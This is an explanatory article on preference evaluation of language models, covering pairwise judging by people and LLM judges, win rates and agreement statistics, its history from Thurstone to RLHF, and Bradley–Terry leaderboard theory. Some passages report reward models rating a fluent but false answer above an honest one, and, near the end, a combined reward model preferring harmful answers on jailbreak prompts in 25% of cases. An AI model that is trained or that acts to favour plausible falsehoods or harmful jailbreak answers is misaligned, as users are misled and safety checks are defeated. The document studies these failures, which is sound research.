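# Preference evaluation: judging AI models' free-form answers by asking people or other models which answer is better

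## How a preference evaluation is run

A preference evaluation compares AI models by their answers to open-ended requests. A judge reads two answers to the same request, each from a different model, and picks the better one. The judge may be a paid annotator, a member of the public or another AI model. Whoever runs the evaluation then combines hundreds or thousands of these choices into a win rate or a ranking. The method applies mainly to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use it to choose between versions of a model and to compare their models with competitors', and public leaderboards use it to rank models.

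The result of a preference evaluation is the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred model A's answer to model B's, such as 59%. A judge may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, more complete, better laid out or friendlier, and the vote alone does not record which. What the percentage measures therefore depends heavily on the procedure, especially on what the evaluators ask judges to look for.

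### Why an answer key will not do

A program can mark some answers but not others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. One asks for the value of f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and a line of code can check that the answer given is 0. Another asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Nobody can list all the correct posts, and two good ones may not share a sentence. The second part of that question asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the first letters, but not whether the post is still engaging.

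The blog post is a free-form response, which means there is no single correct wording to compare it with. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score such text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. A good post about beaches would score badly if the reference were about volcanoes. Zheng and colleagues considered these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. Preference evaluation instead uses a judge who reads the answers.

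### One comparison, step by step

The evaluators start with a request, such as one asking for the difference between a debit card and a credit card. That example comes from *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using 20 requests per language written by native speakers. The evaluators send the request to two models and show the judge both replies, labelled A and B. They hide the models' names so that a famous name cannot sway the choice. They also assign the labels at random for each pair, because some judges tend to favour the reply in a particular position (an order effect). The judge reads both replies and gives a verdict on which is better.

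Most evaluations also allow a tie, but they differ in what a tie means. Watts and colleagues gave their annotators a single "equal" option, to use only if necessary, which covered both two good answers and two useless ones. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), a report on a model that follows instructions in 101 languages, used separate "Both good" and "Both bad" options and added a label for requests that nobody could make sense of. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to follow a framework of Islamic ethics, offered "Tie" and "Both Fail". In its main comparison, 14.4% of verdicts were "Both Fail", and a single tie option would have mixed those failures with pairs of equally good answers.

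### Who judges

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its model for business use, describes a typical evaluation with paid annotators. The annotators wrote most of the requests from scratch, to avoid material that might have been in competitors' training data. Cohere wanted hard requests and measured complexity by counting the separate demands in each one. Asking for a summary counts as one demand, and adding a length limit makes it two. About 800 requests remained after filtering: 350 general, 150 testing reasoning and 300 about code.

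In Cohere's evaluations, the annotator first scores the two answers in each pair separately, from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and may tick labels for common failures. The annotator then chooses one of five options: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B much better. About 65 people take part in a run of 800 comparisons. Cohere ignores the difference between "much" and "slightly" when computing the result. It found that using all five options did not change the ranking of models, though the finer scale helped annotators feel confident in their choices.

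Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where members of the public enter any prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote before learning the models' names. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Cohere saw two drawbacks for its internal testing: a new model often needs several thousand votes before its rating settles, and visitors' prompts tend towards simpler topics.

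An LLM judge is a model that takes the annotator's place. For the Aya evaluation, Üstün and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the request, the two answers and four rules. GPT-4 had to write one sentence comparing the answers and then, on a new line, name its choice or declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each MT-Bench pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. The appeal of LLM judges is that they cost less than human annotators. Üstün and colleagues paid annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour, and Watts and colleagues needed about 90,000 human judgments, at roughly five minutes for each item.

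### What evaluators tell the judge

All of these judges answer the same question on paper. Their instructions give it quite different meanings.

| Evaluation | Judge | What makes an answer "better" |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | Paid annotators | "Choose which is the best answer"; no list of qualities |
| Watts and colleagues | GPT-4 | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, acceptable language, level of detail; no weights |
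| Cohere | Trained annotators | Accuracy for business use, instruction following and style; no published order |
| Üstün and colleagues | Paid annotators | Doing the task first, then grammar, then making sense; personal preference last |
| Üstün and colleagues | GPT-4 | Right language, answers the request, comprehensible, correct and fluent grammar; no stated order |
| Sencar and colleagues | Three senior scholars | Six criteria in rough order of priority, from factual correctness down to overall usefulness |

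The annotators in the Indian study received the least guidance. When both answers were good, their instructions were to "select the very good answer/response out of the two", which only repeats the question. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with six qualities to consider, but no rule for choosing between a more accurate answer and a more detailed one. Some of the disagreement between the annotators and GPT-4 may therefore come from differences in their instructions, although Watts and colleagues describe the two sets as similar.

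Ranked rules remove part of that freedom. Under the Aya instructions, grammar decides only between answers that both do the task, so a fluent reply that misses the point should lose to a clumsy one that answers it. The scholars in the 2026 study had the strictest guideline of the group. It said that an invented quotation or statistic would typically outweigh an answer's other merits, and it told them to ignore headings, bullet points and bold text and to "evaluate the content of the response rather than its presentation". Cohere, by contrast, asks its annotators to assess style, and reports that they particularly liked how Command A handled requests for a certain format or style. A tidy layout could therefore win a vote in Cohere's evaluation but should make no difference in the 2026 study, even though both would report the result as a preference for the better answer.

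### Comparisons, scores and rubrics

A judge can either see two answers and pick the better one, which is called pairwise comparison, or score each answer without seeing another, which is called pointwise scoring. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for LLM judges. In its pointwise version, the answer with the higher score wins.

A rubric breaks the judgment into criteria that are written in advance and scored separately. Watts and colleagues used one alongside their comparisons, with 0 to 2 points for acceptable language, 0 to 2 for task quality and 0 or 1 for freedom from hallucination (invented content). GPT-4 scored each criterion in a separate call, using a description of every score level. For example, an answer scored 1 for task quality if it captured the main theme but missed finer details. A rubric makes the weight of each criterion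 explicit, so readers can dispute it. In this one, an answer loses two of the five points for unacceptable language and one for an invented fact, although the invention may also lower its task-quality score.

Comparing pairs can also take more judgments than scoring answers one at a time. The Hindi part of the study had 20 models, or 190 possible pairs, and comparing each pair on 20 requests took 3,800 comparisons, plus 380 repeats with the answers swapped to test consistency. Scoring the same models on the rubric took 1,200 judgments, one for each of three criteria on 400 answers. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, which is why Cohere compares its models with a fixed competitor instead. But Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift if the evaluators change the judge model.

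Most of the annotators Watts and colleagues asked found comparing answers easier and quicker than scoring them, because they did not have to examine every aspect of an answer. When scoring hallucinations, by contrast, they had to search the web. This suggests that annotators cast some pairwise votes without checking the facts.

### From verdicts to a win rate

The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Cohere computes it as

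win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose a model wins 48 comparisons, ties 22 and loses 30. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (48 + 11) / 100, or 59%. A different hundred requests would have given a different figure, so the win rate should be reported with a margin of error. The individual scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.043, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8.5 points either way, from 50.5% to 67.5%. The model is probably ahead, but the low end of the interval is barely above 50%. Halving the margin would take four times as many comparisons.

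The same arithmetic applies to published results. Cohere's annotators preferred Command A to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 50.4% of the general comparisons. With 350 requests and a similar share of ties, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, so this result is too close to 50% to show which model annotators prefer. Command A's 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is above 50% by far more than that margin.

The margin of error calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, which fails when several people judge the same pair. Sencar and colleagues collected three verdicts on each of 150 pairs and took the majority verdict for each pair before testing for significance. The margin of error also doesn't account for the risk that the judges rewarded the wrong thing.

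How evaluators count ties can change the win rate substantially. Sencar and colleagues keep "Tie" and "Both Fail" in the denominator but give no half credit, so their method would score the example above as 48% against 30%. Zheng and colleagues leave ties out altogether in one of their analyses, which would raise the first figure to 62%. In the 2026 study, the model trained on the scholars' example answers won 51.3% of verdicts against 14.4% for the baseline. Cohere's formula would give that model a win rate of about 68% from the same verdicts. Two win rates are comparable only if the evaluators treated ties alike and used the same opponent. Leaderboards commonly place many models on one scale by fitting something like the Bradley–Terry model, which converts wins and losses into one strength score per system.

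### Measuring agreement between judges

A win rate of 59% could come from judges who agree on nearly every pair or from judges who rarely do. The simplest check is to give two judges the same pairs and count how often their verdicts match. That percentage flatters them, because two people choosing at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance would produce:

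kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree as often as expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. Suppose two judges agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the first answer in half of the pairs and the second in the other half. They would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which is two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

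Chance agreement depends on how many labels there are and how evenly the judges use them. If both judges pick "first" 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. With three equally common labels, chance agreement falls to a third, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. Watts and colleagues reported similar figures. Their annotators chose between A, B and a tie and agreed about 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54 on Fleiss's version of the statistic, which handles more than two judges. Üstün and colleagues had a sample of their pairs judged a second time and found 67.4% agreement and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38.

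Detailed instructions do not guarantee high agreement between judges. The three scholars in the 2026 study had six ordered criteria and had shaped the ethical framework themselves, yet their Fleiss's kappa was only 0.14. All three still preferred the newly trained models to the baseline overall, so judges can disagree on many individual pairs and still agree on which model is better.

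## The record of how comparison became the usual method

### Thurstone's scale of crimes

Psychologists had a method for turning inconsistent choices into a ranking long before language models existed. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, described an experiment in which 266 students compared crimes. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, and the students underlined the more serious offence in each of the 171 pairs. They could not declare a tie and had to choose "even if you have to make a sort of guess".

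Thurstone's central idea was that the size of a majority measures a distance. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart in seriousness than B and C do. To put numbers on this, he assumed that each crime has an average seriousness for the group and that individual impressions scatter around it in a bell curve. If a share p of the judges rate crime 1 above crime 2, then

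S₁ − S₂ = z(p) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

S is a crime's seriousness, σ is the spread of impressions of it, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(55%) is 0.13, the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C if the spreads are equal.

The formula's predictions can be tested. The fitted scale put seduction at 2.273, with a spread of 0.438, and forgery at 1.562, with a spread of 0.613. Thurstone predicted from these figures that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had done so. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

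In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, Thurstone extended the theory to anything people can rank as more or less, including lifted weights, handwriting and children's drawings. The theory first requires specifying what the judges are comparing, but the specification can be broad. For handwriting, he accepted "excellence". He was clear that his crime scale recorded seriousness as the students judged it, and he allowed that they might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

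Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone valued paired comparison because it needed no physical measurement. Its unit was "frankly subjective", yet the results could still be checked against each other. Later adopters often argued instead that choosing between two things is easier than giving either of them a number.

### Machine translation takes up ranking and moves on

Machine translation researchers also had to choose between scores and comparisons. In the 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had people score translations from 1 to 5 on fluency and on adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content survived. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a regular contest between translation systems, used the same scales for its first human evaluation in 2006, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language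 Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The scores were loosely defined. A 3 meant "non-native English" for fluency and "much" of the meaning for adequacy.

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) explains why the next contest added rankings. Nobody had told the judges how many grammatical errors separate one fluency score from the next. Some judges made up their own rules, and others simply used the scores to rank the translations in front of them. So in 2007 the organisers also asked judges to order up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed.

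Judges gave the same fluency score 40% of the time (a kappa of 0.25) and the same adequacy score 38% of the time (a kappa of 0.23). When they ranked whole sentences instead, they agreed on 58% of pairs (a kappa of 0.37) and took 20 seconds a sentence rather than 26. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the fluency and adequacy scales with ranking tasks.

The gain was smaller than those figures suggest. When Callison-Burch and colleagues reduced the five-point scores to verdicts of better, worse or equal, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, closer to the 0.37 for rankings. Annotators also gave two scores in the 26 seconds but only one ranking in the 20 seconds. The researchers call the agreement on rankings "moderate", but 0.37 is only "fair" on the scale they cite.

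According to the research bibliography *Manual Metrics*, David Vilar and three colleagues argued at the same 2007 workshop for comparing systems in pairs, because judges then agreed more with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. Five years later, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) were more skeptical, citing experiments in which judges who saw the same pair of translations twice often changed their verdict.

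WMT kept using ranking until around 2016, when it moved to direct assessment, in which a judge rates a single translation on a slider that converts to a score out of 100. Licht and colleagues attribute the change to how quickly the number of pairs grows as more systems enter. The finer scale also made it easier to correct for harsh and lenient judges.

A ranking also doesn't show a company whether a system is good enough to release, because the best of five systems may still be bad. Microsoft used direct assessment to decide what to ship. In 2015 researchers also proposed the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, in which judges mark specific errors, such as an omission or a wrong capital letter, and a formula combines the counts into one score. The translation industry uses it mainly to check professional translators' work. WMT went from scores to comparisons and back to scores in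 about ten years.

### Chatbots and the wording of the question

Researchers who built chatbots for small talk had their own reasons for adopting comparison. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), who worked at Facebook, noted in *ACUTE-EVAL* that a question like "What are you doing tonight?" has many good answers with hardly a word in common, so people had to judge the replies. They saw faults in both of the usual ways of asking people for those judgments.

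One way to evaluate chatbots was to show annotators two replies and ask which was better. This was cheap and fast, and it did not matter how harshly an annotator scored. If one person tends to give 2s and another 4s, a model's average depends on who judged it, but both can still choose the better of two replies. However, annotators could not tell from a single reply whether a chatbot repeated itself throughout a conversation.

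The other way was to have people chat with the model and then score the whole conversation. That caught the repetition, but the scores again depended on how harsh or lenient each annotator was. The first systems an annotator rated also influenced their later scores, so results from different papers were hard to compare.

ACUTE-EVAL applies pairwise comparison to complete conversations. An annotator reads two conversations side by side, with the chatbots' lines highlighted, and answers a set question by picking one of the two chatbots. Researchers can reuse old conversations, so they can compare a new model with an older one without running the older one again.

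Li and colleagues also tried 13 wordings of the question to find which produced the most agreement. They used hand-picked pairs in which one conversation was between two people and the other involved a weak, repetitive chatbot, and about 20 annotators answered each wording. "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" produced 69.6% agreement. Asking who was more interesting, if one speaker had to be interesting and the other boring, produced 86.7%. For engagingness, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" produced the most agreement, at 87.5%, compared with 82.5% for a plain question about who was more engaging.

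With 20 annotators, each vote counts for five percentage points, so a single vote could account for the last of those differences. The search made the votes more consistent, but Li and colleagues also warn that high agreement does not guarantee that annotators understood the question as intended.

The results also depended on which question people were asked. A chatbot without access to Wikipedia beat one with access in 64% of votes on which was more engaging, but in only 54% of votes on which was more knowledgeable. The two also composed their replies differently, so Wikipedia was not the only difference between them. A single question about which chatbot was "better" would have mixed the two judgments in unknown proportions.

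### The same kind of vote trains the model and grades it

Until then, people had used comparisons mainly to evaluate finished systems. OpenAI also used them in training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that wrote good short summaries of Reddit posts. They collected comparisons rather than scores, citing ACUTE-EVAL in support.

Their method had three steps. First, annotators read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. Second, the researchers trained a reward model, a program that gives any summary a score r, to predict those choices. Training made the following quantity as small as possible:

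loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that annotators prefer the first summary, and a difference of 1 means 73%. Third, they trained the summarising model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for high-scoring summaries. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its original style.

To evaluate the model, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to compare its summaries with those the posts' authors had written. Annotators preferred the model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

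Under this arrangement, if annotators have a bias, training pushes the model towards it, and similar annotators then judge the bias to be an improvement. For example, the models trained by Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced the preference for them by about 5 points. Most of the advantage remained, with the larger model still winning about 65% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that a summary has no correct length, since the choice depends on how one weighs brevity against coverage.

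An earlier project had produced summaries that its annotators liked but its researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore took care over what their annotators understood by a good summary. They trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities near the top of the list generally counted for more, but there were no firm rules for weighing one against another, and annotators were expected to learn this through practice and feedback. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the annotators' votes did reflect the researchers' own standard.

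OpenAI applied the approach to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a chat window that offered two replies at each turn and let the user pick one. The researchers used it to compare models and to collect training data. They usually asked users to pick the more helpful and honest reply, and they called their criteria (helpful, honest and harmless) "subtle and ambiguous".

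### What Anthropic told its annotators

In the next Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret helpfulness "as they see fit". The paper is often the source for the idea that annotators decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, but the instructions in its appendix are more specific than that suggests.

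They asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest response, and to consider whether it was a thoughtful and reasonable attempt to help. A person with a painful problem might need empathy, while someone with a practical question probably wanted a short answer. Workers had to check facts and never reward invented websites or statistics. In one example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, the bad replies included one that cited a made-up figure of 70% of pet owners and one in which the assistant consulted its son Cody, an expert on animals. In another, the model did well by admitting that it could not look up air fares.

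Anthropic defined helpfulness, at least by example, but left open how much each quality should count. It did not expect workers to follow its advice on facts very closely. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, though they could have checked the links by clicking them. The researchers had chosen their regular workers for the quality of their writing and conversation, without testing whether their judgments were sound. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. At one stage, roughly 20 people were supplying about 80% of the data, so a small group's habits had a large influence on what the models learned.

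The link between training and evaluation was even closer than at OpenAI. Bai and colleagues converted win rates into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If one model leads another by d points, its expected win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 174 points corresponds to a 73% win rate, the same probability that Bai and colleagues' reward model assigned to a difference of one unit. They therefore treat win rates, Elo scores and reward scores as interchangeable. Their training data also included the comparisons they had collected from workers to measure one model against another. A rising Elo score showed that training had achieved its aim of producing responses these workers preferred, but a separate test was needed to show whether the responses were also more accurate.

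In one such test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. The first admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The second was fluent and detailed, but it claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues note that the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, which may explain the mistake, but the handful of cases it got confidently wrong were all of this kind.

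### What the automatic tests missed

Researchers would have preferred to test translations without human readers, and they had several automatic measures for doing so, but the results often differed from human judgments. In the 2007 translation contest, human judges ranked entries from the company SYSTRAN first in 32% of cases, more often than anyone else's. Automatic measures such as BLEU ranked SYSTRAN first in 2% of cases and the University of Edinburgh first in 41%, partly because Edinburgh had entered every language pair.

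Word overlap became less useful as models improved. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often ROUGE, the usual overlap measure for summaries, picked the same summary as their annotators. It did so about 57% of the time for models that had learned by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for models trained on human preferences. This is probably because ROUGE rewards resemblance to the reference summary, and by then people preferred the models' summaries to the references. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used human evaluation because ROUGE matched human preferences poorly.

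Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because they have an answer key, but the model does not have to write anything. In one question that Bai and colleagues used, the model chooses among four explanations of why photosynthesis is the foundation of most food webs. A model could choose correctly and still explain photosynthesis badly to a child. Anthropic's two largest models took a set of standard tests, most of them multiple choice, before and after preference training. Their scores stayed about the same when the prompt included worked examples and improved when it did not. Those scores could show that training had not damaged the models' knowledge, but not whether the models had become better assistants.

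### Models take over the judging

By 2022 the remaining obstacle was the cost of human annotators. Stiennon and colleagues had needed thousands of hours of annotators' time. Their reward model was already a kind of automatic judge. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, the larger version agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). But it first had to learn from tens of thousands of human comparisons.

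From 2023, evaluators could skip that step. Zheng and colleagues described the task to GPT-4 in a prompt and had it choose between answers to MT-Bench questions. Anyone who could write a prompt and pay for GPT-4's output could run a preference evaluation after every change to a model, without recruiting annotators.

The prompt then had to explain what the evaluators meant by "better", and different teams wrote very different prompts. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for judging answers to questions on Reddit. It asks the judge to predict which of two answers readers are more likely to upvote, and adds that people often upvote answers for being interesting or entertaining. A judge that predicts upvotes accurately should therefore sometimes choose a funny answer over a correct one.

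Under the paper's prompt for harmful content, an automated judge reads one response and replies yes or no. One criterion is whether the response gives sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care. The wording closely follows Askell and colleagues' brief notes from three years earlier on what "harmless" means, which they had described as at least somewhat subjective.

### The reasons for adopting it, and its place today

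Bai and colleagues made the most general case for comparison. They expected human feedback to be most useful for judgments that people make easily but that are "difficult to formalize and automate". A comparison needs no answer key, and work can start without a rubric. The adopters still wrote guidance, and OpenAI's ran to several pages of definitions and examples, but they didn't have to specify exactly how to weigh accuracy against clarity or brevity. Each annotator decided that for each pair.

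A comparison also produces one number that is easy to understand and test. Li and colleagues needed only a standard binomial test, the kind used to check whether a coin is fair, to decide whether one chatbot had beaten another.

The last reason is that people can judge work that they could not have produced. Stiennon and colleagues thought their approach would extend to tasks where writing a good example takes great skill or a long time. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred one of Anthropic's models to professional writers about 57% of the time, but advised caution about that result. The argument works only as long as readers can recognise good work, and Stiennon and colleagues named tasks that people cannot easily evaluate as a problem for future research.

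Comparison was never universal, even among developers of assistants. Google's LaMDA, a chatbot from the same period as InstructGPT, learned from absolute ratings. Developers and researchers have continued to use comparisons. Cohere combined them with separate scores for Command A in 2025, and Sencar and colleagues combined them with ordered criteria for their models of Islamic ethics in 2026. Both additions brought back some of the structure that early adopters had gladly left out.

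Those two cases show that the method is still in serious use, but not that it dominates. For some tasks, evaluators now have good alternatives, such as a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code, or an LLM judge that applies a rubric. The case for comparison is strongest where neither is easy to set up, as with the travel blog post in MT-Bench. It is unclear how much of current evaluation involves such tasks.

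## Theory: what votes must mean before they can be added up

### One strength score per model

Win rates against different opponents are not comparable, and visitors to public leaderboards don't compare every pair equally often. Leaderboards usually deal with this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that uses each system's strength score, s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

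The chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two scores. A program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The formula closely resembles Thurstone's but uses a slightly different curve instead of the bell curve.

Leaderboards often show these scores on an Elo-style scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the standard conversion, which multiplies s by about 174 and adds 1,500. The 1,500 is arbitrary, because only differences between scores affect the win rate. The Elo formula that Bai and colleagues used converts a lead of d points into a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64%, and a lead of 10 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.944), or about 51.4%.

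A 10-point lead is therefore both small and hard to confirm. It would take about 4,600 direct votes between the two models, not counting ties, to distinguish a 51.4% result from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level. A 100-point lead would take about 50 votes. Gaps are also easy to misjudge. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, note that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena in May 2026, and put the leader's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53%, though the formula gives 57%.

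The Bradley–Terry model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C by four to one, or 80% of the time. These predictions make the model useful for a leaderboard with many systems, but they also depend most on its assumptions.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

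The formula assumes that each model has one level of quality, the same for every voter, which voters perceive with independent random errors. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating all votes as if they came from one average person. They consider it the main conceptual flaw in Arena's method, since some people want concise answers and others want thorough ones.

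Suppose three equally large groups of voters care about different things and rank three models as follows.

| What the group cares about | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

The accuracy and warmth groups prefer A to B, the accuracy and brevity groups prefer B to C, and the brevity and warmth groups prefer C to A. Each of these majorities is two to one, and no ranking can agree with all three.

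Each model wins half of its votes overall, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, when the true figure is 67%, and collecting more votes would not correct the error. Nobody in this example is indifferent between any two of the models, although equal scores would normally suggest that the models are interchangeable.

A single judge can also produce a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for training on preferences, attributes such cycles to the judge relying on different qualities in different comparisons. Someone might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its length and C over A for its tone. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in the verdicts of several small LLM judges too.

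### One percentage, two populations

With only two models there can be no cycle, but very different preferences can still produce the same vote total. Suppose model A writes detailed answers, model B writes brief ones, and A wins 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 Elo points. It could be that everyone finds the two almost equally good and votes almost at random, leaning slightly towards A, or that 55% of voters always want detail and 45% always want brevity. In the first case it hardly matters which model people get. In the second, a company that gives everyone A will disappoint 45% of its users, when it could please all of them by offering a choice of length.

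Both cases produce the same vote total, but asking the same people twice would show which one holds. If everyone is nearly indifferent, a person's two votes will match only about 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), whereas they will always match if voters have firm and opposite tastes.

Public voting sites collect few such repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite an early Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average. They build on an earlier proof that one vote per person can fail to identify the model with the highest average benefit, however many people vote. This can happen because a win rate understates strong preferences. A voter who finds A vastly better than B can add at most one vote for A, and a voter who finds it clearly better adds nearly as much on average.

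Repeated votes on the same pair for the same task show how strong each person's preference is. Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average benefit between any two models. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats per person. Their proof assumes the repeats are independent, which would be false if people remembered their first vote and stuck to it.

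The same ambiguity affects a statistic that seems to show disagreement directly. Moondra and colleagues calculated that about 72% of the decisive votes in an Arena dataset were cancelled out by someone else's opposite vote on the same pair of models. But if A wins 55 votes and B wins 45, 90 of the 100 votes cancel, whether the voters are divided or merely unsure. Two models 100 Elo points apart would produce 72% even if all the voters had identical tastes and differed only by random error.

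Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a (best) to f (worst) and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten groups of equal size have more varied rankings. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pair by 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking, a to f. If each person then tries the top three models, everyone in the varied population finds their favourite of the six, but 40% of people in the divided population find only the three they like least.

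### Hidden context and the Borda count

In these examples, the votes depend on something the evaluators did not record, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context. It can be the voter's identity, the quality the voter had in mind or the instructions an annotator received. The paper's main theorem describes the result of pooling such votes and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them.

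They proved that the fitted scores put the options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average win rate against the others. In an election, this is equivalent to having each voter rank all the candidates and giving a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, spread evenly over all pairs. Under those conditions, apart from a small technical correction, the best-fitting scores predict each option's actual total of wins, so an option with more wins must get a higher score.

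This can rank a model below one that it beats in direct votes. Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70%, because B wins 40% of its votes against A and all of its votes against C. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B first. Its fitted scores put B about 53 Elo points ahead of A, which implies that B wins 58% of their direct votes, when it actually wins 40%. If C had not been on the list, A would have come first.

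The Borda count can also differ from the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, whose makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit of benefit each from seeing it, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. The average benefit of showing it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, yet 80% of the votes go against it.

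Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted order can be wrong even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average benefit in every pair. This happens in the example with A, B and C if the 60% who like A gain a great deal from it and nobody else cares much. No other analysis of the votes can solve this in general, because different patterns of benefit can produce the same votes.

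The fitted order does match average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent across options. Ordinary random error can meet that condition, but it fails when a model that half its users love and half dislike competes with one that everybody finds acceptable. Average benefit is also not always the better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

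They tested the effects of hidden context on Anthropic's training data, in which some workers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both. The combined model was a compromise that neither group of workers had been asked for. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, it scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model. On ordinary requests, it picked the more helpful answer 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model and about 50% for the harmlessness model.

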